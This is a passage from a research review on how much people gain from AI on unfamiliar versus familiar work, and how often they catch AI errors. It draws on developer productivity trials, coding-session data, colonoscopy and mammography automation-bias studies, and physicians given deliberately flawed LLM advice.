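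Her catch rate is still 30% in this example, but she rejects good and bad answers equally often, so it no longer reflects any ability to tell them apart. A catch rate therefore means little unless we also know how often the same person rejects correct work. If her checks are no better than chance, she gets the most from a reliable AI by not checking its answers. That is sensible when errors do little harm, but it leaves her with no protection against serious ones.

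The problem extends beyond novices and biology. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite a 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone of more than 100 experiments, in which people working with AI did worse on average than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better. The combination worked well for the support agents, possibly because they knew the job and could ignore a suggestion without penalty.

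### How far the older figures still apply

Most of this evidence comes from models that are now very old. The support agents had a version of GPT-3, the writers had GPT-3.5, and the consultants and the Kenyan business owners had GPT-4. Even recent papers can report results from old models. *Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports one of the largest trials, which took place in January and February 2024.

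The trial involved 5,940 customer service agents at the Chinese online retailer Alibaba, all with less than a year in the job. The company gave about half of them, chosen at random, an assistant that suggested what a customer's problem was and how to solve it. With the assistant, the weakest fifth of agents received customer ratings about 0.8 points higher on a five-point scale. The best fifth received ratings almost 0.3 points lower, and slightly more of their customers came back with the same problem. Across all agents, ratings rose a little and the share of customers who came back didn't change.

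The figure of 0.8 may be too high. Ratings for the weakest agents with the assistant rose by about 0.8 in total, so attributing the whole rise to AI implies that equally weak agents without it barely improved. That would be odd in a group selected for four weeks of low ratings, since some of them had probably just been unlucky and their ratings would tend to rise anyway. The estimated loss among the best agents may also be too large, because some of them had probably just been lucky.

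The best agents used the AI's suggestions in 18% of their chats, compared with 39% for the weakest, so overreliance does not obviously explain that loss. The best agents also spent more time in other customers' chats and took longer to reply, so Ni and colleagues suspect that the assistant disrupted a routine that had worked well. If so, AI can hurt skilled people even when its suggestions are good.

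Better models should change the findings about experts most. Suppose a novice succeeds 30% of the time alone and an expert 80%, and both accept whatever the AI produces. An AI that is right 80% of the time raises the novice's success rate by 50 percentage points and the expert's by none. An AI that is right 95% of the time raises the novice's by 65 points and the expert's by 15. So the old result that the best workers gain almost nothing is probably out of date on many tasks, but the result that weaker workers gain more could well still hold.

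This reasoning applies to work that the AI can finish alone. It is less helpful for running a business or editing an article, where people still have to choose among suggestions or decide what to keep. The biology novices had much stronger models than the Kenyan owners and still missed many of the right answers available to them. Better models would give people better options, but wouldn't necessarily make them better at choosing. The workplace trials tested assistants that drafted text or gave advice, so their results may not apply to agents that carry out a whole analysis. Anthropic's data on coding sessions come from such agents, but they are more about familiarity with the task than skill in a field.

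Nearly all of these studies measured the quality of the work through a grader, a customer, an answer key or a shop's profits, rather than through the user's own judgment. That makes the gains more trustworthy than users' impressions, but it doesn't show whether the users could have judged the work themselves. A weak writer who submitted ChatGPT's press release got a better grade whether or not she recognised its quality. Noy and Zhang also chose tasks that didn't depend on precise facts, so their graders had little reason to look for factual errors that a user might have missed.

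The Alibaba trial comes closest to testing the users' judgement. Ni and colleagues compared the problem that the AI suggested with the one that the agent recorded at the end of the chat. The weakest agents used 40.4% of the suggestions that matched and 37.0% of those that didn't, while the best agents used 19.7% and 15.5%. Both groups were only slightly more likely to use a matching suggestion, and the best agents were hardly more selective than the weakest. But these figures don't measure how often agents caught the AI's mistakes, because a mismatch isn't always the AI's mistake and an agent who accepts a wrong diagnosis may also record it.

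## Does the same person gain more from AI on unfamiliar tasks?

The larger gains of weaker workers don't show whether the same person gains more from AI on unfamiliar tasks than on familiar ones. Few experiments have compared the two directly. The closest is METR's 2025 trial, which became well known for a different result.

### Experienced developers in their own code

For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), METR recruited 16 developers who had worked on their open-source projects for an average of five years. The developers completed 246 real tasks, such as fixing bugs and adding features, which took about two hours each. A simulated coin flip determined whether the developer could use AI on each task. When AI was allowed, they mainly used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, and the models Claude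 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet.

The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and after the study they believed it had cut it by 20%. They actually took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. The models they used are now far out of date, so the 19% figure no longer applies. The developers' misjudgment may be more lasting, because it was about how long their own work took.

In the numerical model, a user overrates her gain because she doesn't notice some of the AI's errors. These developers overrated theirs because they didn't notice how much total delay the errors caused. Each finished change went through its project's usual review, which lets few flaws through, so the errors mostly slowed them down before the work was done. They accepted fewer than 44% of Cursor's suggestions, and one spent at least an hour trying to solve a problem with AI before throwing the code away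 and writing the solution by hand.

For tasks in the second half of the study, the developers also rated in advance how well they knew the work. One scale ran from 1 (had never done this type of task) to 5 (expert at it), and another from 1 (needed extensive documentation) to 3 (could do it entirely from memory). Becker and colleagues used each scale to split the tasks into two groups of roughly equal size. They report that AI slowed the developers more on tasks rated 4 or 5 for familiarity, and more on tasks for which they needed little reference material.

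This is the most direct evidence that AI helps the same people more with unfamiliar work, but Becker and colleagues consider it only moderate evidence. It uses half of the 246 tasks, and dividing those by familiarity and by whether the developer had AI leaves small groups. Becker and colleagues also looked at 20 possible causes of the slowdown and warn against relying on any single one, because the trial was too small to test so many.

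The coin flip decided who had AI, but familiarity wasn't randomised. The tasks developers knew best may have been in specialised parts of the code that AI handles badly no matter who uses it. The difference between familiar and unfamiliar tasks may also partly reflect differences between people who call themselves experts and people who don't. All the tasks came from projects the developers had worked on for years, so even the "unfamiliar" ones weren't very unfamiliar.

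The paper also labels ratings of 1 and 2 on the second scale "low needs", although a 1 meant needing extensive documentation. This is probably a wording error, but if the analysis used the labels that way, the second result would be reversed.

The developers' comments fit this split. One was using Git hooks, scripts that run automatically at certain steps of managing code, for the first time and estimated that the task would have taken three more hours without AI. Another thought no agent could do better than the dedicated maintainer of a very specialised part of the code. Developers also knew things about their projects that nobody had written down, such as which odd line had to stay so that older software would keep working. So AI may help less with familiar work both because the person needs less help and because the AI lacks knowledge that the person has. However, these are the developers'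 own impressions, and they misjudged AI's effect on their time by about 40 percentage points.

A smaller slowdown also doesn't show that AI speeds people up. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) tested whether it does when people work on something entirely new. In the study, 52 programmers were given two short tasks in Trio, a Python library for programs that do several things at once. None had used Trio, but all had more than a year of Python experience and over half had been coding for at least seven years. Half of the 52 could consult a chat assistant built on GPT-4o, which could write the full solution to both tasks.

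People with the AI assistant were not significantly faster. All 26 of them finished both tasks, while four of the 26 people without it ran out of time. Some people with the assistant spent much of their time deciding what to ask it, in one case 11 of the 35 minutes allowed.

An earlier pilot with 20 people found that AI clearly saved time. Several people without AI had struggled with ordinary Python syntax unrelated to Trio, so Shen and Tamkin added hints about it to the main study. Much of the time saved in the pilot may therefore have come from AI filling gaps in people's basic Python. A current coding agent would need far less prompting than a chat assistant did, so it would probably save more time on tasks like these.

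### The follow-up that developers did not want to join

METR (2026) tried to update its result with a second trial, which began in August 2025 and covered more than 800 tasks and 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial. Those ten took 18% less time with AI (confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more), and the new recruits took 4% less (from 15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include no effect.

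METR considers these estimates unreliable and thinks they probably understate how much time AI was saving. A growing share of developers didn't want to do half of their work without AI, and some declined to take part. The pay had also dropped from $150 to $50 an hour. Of those who joined, 30% to 50% said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One avoided submitting anything that would take two hours with AI but 20 without. Another finished none of the tasks assigned to be done without AI. Developers who ran several agents at once also struggled to say how long each task had taken.

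If AI helps most with unfamiliar work, the tasks that developers held back are probably the ones where this effect would have appeared. But they may also have held back tasks because they were long or dull, so we can't infer from their reluctance whether familiarity matters.

TFD (2026), in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, split the remaining tasks by whether developers had expected AI to save at least an hour. AI cut the time taken by 12% on tasks where they had expected this and by 5% on the others. This suggests that developers have some idea of where AI will help. But TFD picked the one-hour threshold partly because it produced a larger difference, and gives no margins of error. A threshold in hours also favours long tasks, whether or not they are unfamiliar.

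### Succeeding with AI and gaining from it

In Anthropic's analysis of about 400,000 coding sessions, people who knew the task better did better with AI, which at first seems to suggest that people gain less from AI on unfamiliar tasks. Claude read each transcript and rated the user's expertise at the task on a five-point scale, based on how precisely they gave directions, what they asked Claude to verify, and whether they corrected Claude or Claude corrected them. A session counted as a verified success if the user achieved what they set out to do and the transcript contained firm evidence of it, such as passing tests or saved changes that matched the task.

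Users rated as novices reached verified success in 15% of their sessions, compared with 28% to 33% for users rated intermediate or higher. When a session ran into trouble, novices gave up without having produced any code 19% of the time, while everyone else did so 5% to 7% of the time.

These figures are consistent with the split in METR's first trial. They measure how often people succeed with AI, while uplift also depends on how often they would have succeeded without it. In the numerical model, a person using AI gets a correct result 96% of the time on familiar work and 86% of the time on unfamiliar work. Without AI, she would get one 80% and 20% of the time. AI therefore adds 66 percentage points on unfamiliar work and only 16 on familiar work, even though she still succeeds more often on familiar work.

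The same reasoning applies to Anthropic's sessions, where the success rates of novices and other users differed by at most 18 percentage points. If the gap would have been wider without AI, the novices gained more from using AI. That is plausible for many programming tasks, but nobody knows, because every session in the data involved Claude.

Part of the gap may come from the way Anthropic measured it. Someone who asks Claude to run tests looks more expert to the classifier, and those tests, if they pass, also count as evidence of success. Claude may also correct a user often because the session is going badly for some other reason, which makes the user look like a novice. Anthropic compared sessions with the same kind of work, estimated value, month and subject, but this doesn't remove the overlap between the measures of expertise and success. There is still a gap under a looser measure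 of success that doesn't require passing tests. Novices at least partly succeeded 77% of the time, compared with 91% to 92% for users rated intermediate or higher.

Intermediate users and experts differed little. People in software jobs also reached verified success only slightly more often than people in other jobs (30% compared with 26%). A working knowledge of the task therefore seems to bring most of the benefit, even for people who aren't programmers. The writing experiment at IG is consistent with this.

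### Work that nobody would have done without AI

Comparing the time a task takes with and without AI makes sense only if the person would have done the task anyway. On unfamiliar work, they might have given up or never started. In Anthropic's survey of its own staff, respondents estimated that 27% of the work they did with Claude wouldn't have happened without it. One backend engineer, who usually works on the parts of a program that users never see, built a complex user interface with Claude. The result surprised the designers, and the engineer admitted to writing only the prompts.

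In August 2026, Choudhuri, Butler and colleagues asked developers at Microsoft whether AI let them do anything at work that they couldn't do before (*To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before*, 2026). Of the 331 whose answers they analysed, 24% described work beyond their own skill, knowledge or capacity. One had never had time to learn the tools for building the visible part of a website but could now contribute to it. Another could now analyse data without help from colleagues who knew SQL.

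Yet 45% described doing familiar work faster, even though the question asked for something new. The 24% also includes people who gained capacity more than skill, for instance by running a team of agents. Only about 9% of the developers Choudhuri and colleagues invited replied, and those with something to report may have been more willing to answer.

Anthropic has also surveyed 81,000 users of Claude. According to The Decoder, 48% of those who described a specific effect on their productivity said the main benefit was a wider range of skills, and 40% said it was speed. The respondents were volunteers with personal accounts, and people who work alone may be more likely to report new abilities than people whose employer gave them the tool.

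New work isn't always worth much. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on how the question was worded. For example, a researcher may use AI to build an interactive dashboard that would have taken her far longer by hand, but the project may hardly need one.

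This probably inflates the apparent gain on unfamiliar work in particular. When people estimate how long an unfamiliar task would have taken without AI, they have to include the time needed to learn how to do it, even if they would never have spent that time. The researcher with the employee records might say that the agent saved her two weeks. But if she would otherwise have dropped the question, her gain is the value of the answer, which could be small, or negative if the answer is wrong.

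People may overestimate value as well as speed. Seven of METR's respondents claimed at least a tenfold increase in value on two or more of its questions. METR could check the public output of two of them, and concluded that both had overstated the increase. METR's own staff, who knew about the 2025 trial, reported the smallest increases of any group.

### What people hand over

The engineer who once asked Claude for SQL but not for Python decided what to delegate based only on familiarity. Several others in Anthropic's survey also wanted the work to be simple or easy to check. Some delegated work that was boring, separate from the rest of a project, or meant to be thrown away after use. More than half of respondents said they could "fully delegate" at most a fifth of their work.

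Some kept familiar work for themselves because they knew so much about their team's code that explaining it to Claude would take longer than doing the job. METR's developers gave much the same reason. If this is common, people will tend to delegate unfamiliar work even when AI is no better at it, because they have less to explain.

Other staff preferred to use Claude within their expertise, where they could better judge its work. A security engineer recalled a solution from Claude that was "really smart in the dangerous way", like something a very talented junior engineer might propose. Someone without security experience would probably have accepted it.

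Familiarity can also affect how people delegate. One employee in Anthropic's survey tells Claude exactly what to look for on subjects they know well. On other subjects, they often ask Claude to be the expert and suggest what to consider, so they delegate some of the judgement as well as the work.

The coding sessions show a similar pattern on a larger scale. Anthropic reports that users made, on average, about 70% of the decisions about what to do but only about 20% of the decisions about how to do it. The researcher's analysis of the employee records went wrong on a decision about how to do it, the use of Cox regression.

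Yet Claude did less on its own for novices, taking about five actions per instruction, compared with about twelve for experts. Experts seem able to describe a larger piece of work before they need to look at it again. This counts a little against the idea that people delegate most where they know least, but users don't necessarily check Claude's work just because it stops sooner.

Anthropic's alignment and safety researchers also use Claude outside their main field. They and one other team used it to build interfaces more than anyone else in the company, often to chart their data, although building interfaces was only 7.5% of their use. A researcher can compare a chart with the numbers behind it, so this unfamiliar work is fairly easy to check. It is therefore weak evidence of whether the same people would delegate work they couldn't check.

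### Does unfamiliarity wear off?

If people learn a subject by using AI on it, they will soon be able to check the AI's work there, and the risk will be temporary. Some of the Microsoft developers surveyed by Choudhuri and colleagues described learning this way. One said that tailored answers made it much faster to learn about subjects outside their field, and another had AI set them a series of steps and challenges.

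Shen and Tamkin measured learning directly, with a quiz that everyone took without AI after the two tasks in Trio. Those who had used the assistant scored about four points lower out of 27, which Shen and Tamkin report as a 17% difference (p = 0.01). The gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code, the skill people would need to check an AI's work in Trio. People without AI had run into more errors during the tasks, typically three compared with one, and more of these involved the library's central ideas. Shen and Tamkin think people learned a lot from fixing those errors.

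The average hides large differences in how people used the assistant:

| How people used the assistant | Number of people | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asked for code, then asked questions about it | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |
| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and fixed errors themselves | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |
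| Asked only for code | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Began with questions, then asked for all the code | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Repeatedly asked the assistant to fix or check their code | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |

People who let the AI write the code could still learn from it if they asked afterwards how the code worked. Those who relied on the AI to check their code learned the least. But the groups were tiny and people chose their own approach, so those who asked good questions may already have been better programmers.

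The experiment took about an hour, and the participants had no reason to learn Trio beyond that. Someone who needs the library at work would have months to learn it and more reason to try. But Shen and Tamkin expect people to learn even less from coding agents, which leave users with less to do than a chat assistant does.

People's output with AI also doesn't show which of them are learning. In *When the Scaffold Stays On*, Yao (2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a site for practising competitive programming that doesn't enforce limits on AI. Two users can produce the same results with AI even if one uses it to practise better and the other uses it to avoid practising. Yao linked the users to supervised contests that ban AI, and found patterns consistent with the contests admitting the first kind of user and excluding the second. An employer who sees only finished work can't use such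 a test to tell them apart.

People may also lose skills they already have. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues of colonoscopies in four Polish centres before and after doctors began using AI that marks possible growths on the screen. When the 19 experienced doctors worked without AI, they found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of colonoscopies in the three months before its introduction and 22.4% in the three months after. The study wasn't randomised, so differences in patients or season might explain some of the drop.

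A larger Norwegian trial found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies. The six experienced doctors found polyps of at least five millimetres in 28.3% of patients without AI, 26.7% with it and 27.2% when they worked without it again. These differences could easily be due to chance.

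The two studies conflict less than they seem to. In Norway, an experienced doctor's odds of finding a polyp after the AI was removed were 0.93 times what they had been at the start (confidence interval 0.76 to 1.12). The Polish figure for adenomas was 0.69 (0.53 to 0.89). The intervals overlap, so both results are consistent with a real loss smaller than the Polish estimate.

The seven less experienced doctors in Norway are closer to someone using AI on unfamiliar work. They found polyps in 31.9% of patients before using AI, 39.5% with it and 36.3% after it was removed. Once Pedersen and colleagues adjusted for differences between the doctors, the rate after AI was hardly better than the rate before it. AI helped these doctors while they had it, but there is no sign that using it made them better without it. However, three of the seven did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the final period, so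 the trial could have missed a modest improvement.

In both studies, the doctors still examined patients themselves while the AI pointed things out. A programmer who hands a task to an agent gives up much more of the practice. The "paradox of supervision" is that people need coding skills to supervise Claude but may lose them by relying on it. One engineer in Anthropic's survey said that fixing a difficult bug by hand used to mean reading a lot of code irrelevant to the bug, which taught them how the system worked. Claude now takes them straight to the problem. Choudhuri and colleagues call developers who end up approving work they can no longer judge "hollow orchestrators", but they didn't measure how many there are.

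Other engineers at Anthropic were less worried. Some thought they could recover the skills if they needed them. Others compared the change to earlier ones, such as when new languages began to handle the computer's memory automatically and most programmers no longer needed to understand it. But those languages handled memory reliably, while programmers still have to check what Claude writes and so still need to know how code works.

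A few of the engineers solve some problems without Claude to stay in practice. The researcher with the employee records could try something less demanding, such as asking the agent what Cox regression assumes each time it uses the method. Otherwise, she might be no better at checking her tenth analysis than her first. But asking takes time. In Shen and Tamkin's experiment, the five people who had the assistant write and explain the code took 24 minutes on average, while people without AI took about 23.

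## Do people miss more AI errors in fields they know less well?

A statistician should have a better chance than the researcher of noticing that the 30% figure is misleading. Experimenters can measure how much better by showing the same AI errors to people with different levels of skill and seeing who accepts them. Most such experiments come from medicine, where cases usually have a known diagnosis and students, general doctors and specialists can all attempt them.

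### What psychologists knew before chatbots

Automation bias is an old problem in aviation and healthcare. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a study of hiring software, quotes a standard definition that covers two kinds of error. People make an omission error when they miss a problem because the system didn't flag it, and a commission error when they follow a wrong recommendation. The researcher made both, first by not looking into the assumptions behind Cox regression because the agent never warned her about them, and then by accepting the 30%.

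*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviewed experiments on automation bias and on complacency, or poor monitoring of a system that usually works. People become complacent when manual tasks compete with the automated one for their attention. Complacency affects experts as well as novices, and practice alone doesn't eliminate it.

According to PSQH's *Understanding of Human Over-Reliance on Technology*, people are less likely to question a system once it seems to be right at least 70% of the time. They are also less prone to over-reliance when they feel confident in their own decisions (the article cites a 2012 review by Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt, among others). People usually feel less confident in fields they know less well, which is one reason to expect them to miss more AI errors there. But the same finding also suggests that an overconfident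 novice might reject an AI's correct answers as well as its errors.

Some remedies have worked in flight simulators. *Check the box!*, another study of hiring software, describes experiments in which people showed less automation bias when they were responsible for overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions. Telling people about the bias and encouraging them to verify the system also helped. Two-person crews were as prone to the bias as people working alone.

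### Laypeople and physicians judging photographs of skin

The most detailed recent comparison of experts and non-experts concerns skin disease. *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025; published in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026) reports two experiments.

In one experiment, 623 people without medical training took a short tutorial, then judged from photographs whether moles were harmless or melanomas, a dangerous skin cancer. Each person judged 12 photographs twice, and the AI was right about ten and wrong about two. Some people saw only the AI's answer and its confidence level. Others also saw a heat map of the parts of the image that had influenced the AI, similar photographs, or a written explanation from GPT-4V, an early OpenAI model that could interpret images.

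The table shows how much the AI changed people's accuracy, in percentage points:

| What came with the AI's answer | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong | All photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence level only | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar photographs | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

The written explanations made people follow the AI more often, whether it was right or wrong. Their accuracy still improved because the AI was right five times out of six. If the AI had been right less than about 61% of the time and people had followed it just as readily, the written explanations would have made them less accurate than they were alone. A layperson at home has no easy way to tell whether a chatbot is accurate enough to help.

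These figures also give equal weight to missed melanomas and false alarms. Nearly all the improvement came from harmless moles, which people recognised about 11 percentage points more often with AI. Half of the photographs showed melanomas, so the overall gain of about six points implies a gain of only about one point for melanomas.

A separate model made the diagnoses, and Xu and colleagues told GPT-4V to justify each one briefly, using only signs it was certain of. GPT-4V rarely invented anything, but it often cited features that were ambiguous or only partly present. The experiment therefore shows what happens when a fluent language model argues for a wrong answer it was given. A chatbot that had to reach its own diagnosis might express more doubt, and Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their instructions may have produced a confident tone.

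In the other experiment, 153 primary care physicians had the harder task of typing in up to three possible diagnoses for each photograph. Without AI, their first choice was right only 11.5% of the time. The AI, which was right about 79% of the time, raised this by an average of 21.5 percentage points. The physicians' accuracy rose when the AI was right and barely changed when it was wrong, although the abstract describes them as benefiting "irrespective of AI accuracy".

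Zewe reports a plausible explanation from Xu for the contrast in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*. A clinician already has a diagnosis in mind and checks the AI's explanation against what she knows, while a layperson uses it to form an opinion. The statistician and the researcher differed in much the same way, because the researcher had no view about the mentoring scheme's effect until the agent gave her one.

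### Did the physicians really catch the errors?

The physicians' steady accuracy is weaker evidence than it looks, because it was too low for wrong suggestions to reduce it much. A wrong suggestion lowers someone's score only if she would otherwise have been right. The physicians saw about 380 wrong suggestions. If they were as accurate on those photographs as on the rest, they would have got only about 44 right without the AI. The laypeople, who chose between two options, were right 70% of the time without AI, so wrong suggestions could lower their accuracy far more.

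Accuracy also can't show how often the physicians noticed that the AI was wrong. Suppose a physician thinks a rash is psoriasis, the AI suggests eczema, and the patient has Lyme disease. If she switches to eczema, she has accepted an AI error, but her score stays the same because she was already wrong. The physicians were wrong on nearly nine photographs in ten, so this could have happened often.

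With the AI's help, the physicians' first choice was right about 33% of the time, although the AI itself was right on about 79% of the photographs. They must therefore have ranked more than half of its correct suggestions below first place or left them out. Many went second or third, since the right diagnosis was among their three choices about 60% of the time. So the physicians may have been cautious about the AI's suggestions in general, without being especially good at telling right ones from wrong ones.

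For a fairer comparison, Xu and colleagues gave the physicians' task to 320 medical students. The students relied on the AI more than the physicians did, whether it was right or wrong. Xu and colleagues call people "deferential" if they got a photograph right only when the AI did. After adjustment for other differences, the share of deferential people was 6.7 percentage points lower among physicians than among students (confidence interval 0.4 to 13.0), and 7.3 points lower among people who knew more about skin disease than among those who knew less.

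This supports the claim that expertise helps, but the label also applies to people who find the task hard. A physician who ignored the AI and was right 11.5% of the time would have roughly a three-in-four chance of being wrong on every photograph where the AI was wrong, and so of being labelled deferential. If students were less accurate than physicians on their own, that could explain some of the gap between the groups. The same problem affects Xu and colleagues' finding that the most deferential people had the lowest accuracy before they saw the AI's advice.

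Experience didn't bring steady improvement either. When Xu and colleagues analysed physicians and students together, the share of deferential people was 16.4 points lower among those with 10 to 20 years of medical experience than among those with one to three years. Among those with more than 20 years, it was only 3.1 points lower than in the one-to-three-year group, though the margin of error was wide enough to allow for a large difference in either direction. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes resilience as having "scaled directly with real-world clinical experience", but this analysis didn't show that pattern.

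Seeing the AI's diagnosis first may also make some physicians more deferential. Half of the participants made their own diagnosis before seeing the AI's, and the other half saw the AI's first. Among physicians who read written explanations, the share who were deferential was 19 percentage points higher when they saw the AI's diagnosis first. This figure is rough because the experiment divided 153 physicians among eight conditions, or about 19 in each. The order had no detectable effect on participants' final accuracy.

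Physicians' confidence is the clearest sign that they used the explanations differently from laypeople. Without AI, their confidence was almost uncorrelated with their accuracy (0.08). With written explanations, the correlation rose to 0.49, and the improvement held even when the AI was wrong. For laypeople, a written explanation of a wrong answer weakened the correlation. The explanations seem to have helped physicians tell when to doubt themselves, even though they improved physicians' accuracy less than a prediction alone did.

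### Radiologists who saw the same wrong suggestions

Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, avoid most of these problems because all of their participants did the same task and did it reasonably well. They asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. With each mammogram, they showed a rating that they had chosen themselves but presented as the output of a new AI system. The first ten ratings were correct, so that the radiologists would trust the system, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

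*Augmentation or erosion?* gives the results by experience:

| Radiologists | Rated correctly when the AI was right | Rated correctly when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

This mammogram study is the best direct evidence that people who know a field less well miss more of an AI's errors in it. When the AI's suggestion was wrong, very experienced radiologists still read the mammogram correctly more than twice as often as inexperienced ones. But they got more than half of those mammograms wrong, and moderately experienced radiologists did little better than beginners. Most of the improvement in catching errors therefore came between moderate and high experience, whereas in Anthropic's coding sessions a working knowledge of the task seemed to bring most of the benefit.

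When the AI was right, the three groups of radiologists performed almost equally well. Their difference in skill showed only when the AI was wrong, so someone who saw only the cases it got right couldn't tell which radiologists could do the job without help.

The inexperienced radiologists had good reason to defer. They rated the AI's accuracy at a median of nine out of ten and their own skill at two out of ten, according to Diagnostic Imaging's *What a New Study Reveals About AI, Bias, and Mammography Assessment*. They had also just seen it read ten mammograms in a row correctly. Someone who knows she is bad at a task and has a helper that seems good at it would be foolish to overrule the helper whenever they disagree, but she has no way to tell which disagreements to take seriously.

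The experiment can't show whether the AI left anyone worse off, because nobody read the mammograms without it. Inexperienced radiologists would probably have scored less than 79.7% alone, so the large drop in their accuracy reflects both help from right suggestions and harm from wrong ones. An AI that is wrong 30% of the time is also unusually bad. If the radiologists behaved the same way with an AI that was wrong 5% of the time, the inexperienced would get about 77% of mammograms right and the very experienced about 80%, a gap of about three points instead of nearly ten. But they might behave differently, because people check less when errors are rare.

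In the numerical model, people catch 90% of the AI's errors on familiar work and 30% on unfamiliar work. The radiologists' results suggest that 45% and 20% might be more realistic, at least for visual work. At those rates, if an accepted error does as much harm as a correct result does good, AI is still worth far more on unfamiliar work (0.54) than on familiar work (0.02). If an accepted error does ten times as much harm, AI does net harm on both, and slightly more on familiar work (−0.72 compared with −0.54), because experts would have done well alone and gain little to offset the AI's errors. If experts miss half of those errors, people can't make high-stakes delegation safe just by delegating only the work they know well.

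Another mammography experiment helps explain how people with the right knowledge fail to use it. When the AI failed to mark a cancer, the median share of cancers that radiologists found fell from 71% to 39%, according to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*. Eye-tracking showed that they looked at the cancers less often and for less time, which gave them less chance to recognise them.

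This is an omission error, which may be the more worrying kind for research. A reviewer can examine a wrong claim, but if an AI's report leaves out a check that the AI should have made, there may be nothing on the page to disagree with. The script for the employee records did not test whether the effect of mentoring fades.

Among specialists, further experience may make less difference. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (2024) compared dermatologists' accuracy when they saw only an AI's predictions with their accuracy when they also saw explanations. The explanations helped on average, but among the 61 dermatologists in the analysis, the size of the improvement did not correlate with experience. The improvement measures only how much the explanations helped, so an experienced dermatologist could gain little from them and still be better at catching errors.

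### Trained physicians and optional advice

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a trial from the summer of 2025 in which doctors, unlike the radiologists, could choose whether to look at the AI's output. The 44 physicians, all in Pakistan, had completed 20 hours of training on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically.

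The physicians had 75 minutes to work through six written cases and could consult diagnostic advice from GPT-4o as well as their usual reference sources. For half of the physicians, the experimenters had inserted errors into the advice on three of the cases. The trial's registration, Veeva's *Automation Bias in Physician LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*, describes these errors as subtle but identifiable by trained doctors. Other physicians, who didn't know which group each participant was in, then scored the diagnoses and the reasoning behind them.

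Physicians given sound AI advice scored 84.9% on average, and those given flawed advice scored 73.3%. After adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points (confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The group given flawed advice named the right diagnosis as their first choice in 76.1% of cases, compared with 90.5% for the group given sound advice. The flawed advice contained errors in only half of the cases, so if the harm was confined to those cases, scores on them fell by nearly 30 points. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, only about 70% of physicians consulted the advice, so the average also includes some who never looked at it.

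Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu object that the trial shows the effect of wrong information from any source. A physician who reads a colleague's mistaken note or a textbook error will also tend to get the case wrong. They have a point, because nobody in the trial received the same wrong advice under a different label, so the result can't show that physicians trust an AI more than they would trust a person. The trial also had no group that worked without advice, so physicians with the flawed advice may have done as well as they would have alone.

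The objection is less reassuring for people who want to delegate work to AI, because if doctors accept wrong advice from any plausible source, they will accept it from AI too, and an AI can supply much more of it than a colleague can. If the objection is right, teaching people about the particular weaknesses of language models might not help much, because they struggle with plausible errors of every kind. That would fit with the trial, in which physicians were still vulnerable after 20 hours of such teaching, though the trial had no untrained group, so we can't tell whether the teaching helped a little.

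Knowing about AI is different from knowing the task. Horowitz and Kahn (2024), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested 9,000 adults in nine countries on identifying aircraft with advice from an AI. People who knew least about AI tended to distrust it, people who knew a little relied on it too much, and the bias levelled off among those who knew most. A short course on AI could therefore make some people more trusting of it. Someone judging whether a reviewer will catch an AI's statistical errors should probably ask about her knowledge of statistics before her knowledge of AI.

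In *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration*, Teng, Tan and colleagues (2026) tested 111 medical students who were new to diagnosis. Misleading explanations made the students significantly less accurate, while correct explanations gave no significant improvement over having none. In Xu and colleagues' experiment, laypeople gained from correct explanations but lost more from wrong ones. If beginners generally lose more from a bad explanation than they gain from a good one, an AI's explanations are worth reading only if the AI is right most of the time.

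### Checking against a source

People assessing medical images have little to go on except their own judgement. Much research work, though, can be checked against a source, such as a dataset or the paper it summarises. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) studied a task of this kind, in which non-experts checked facts that an AI had extracted from articles about conservation. The articles came from a site for general readers, but the researchers expected participants not to know the details about particular threatened animals.

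Each participant judged whether the AI had correctly extracted details such as where a study took place, what it found and what it recommended. The AI had got everything right, so the experimenters asked it to write plausible but false answers, then edited them to match the true ones in style. On average, 30% of the answers were false. One group checked the answers against the full article. Another saw the three paragraphs that an ordinary search algorithm had picked out as most relevant to each answer. A third read an AI's explanation of why the answer was appropriate.

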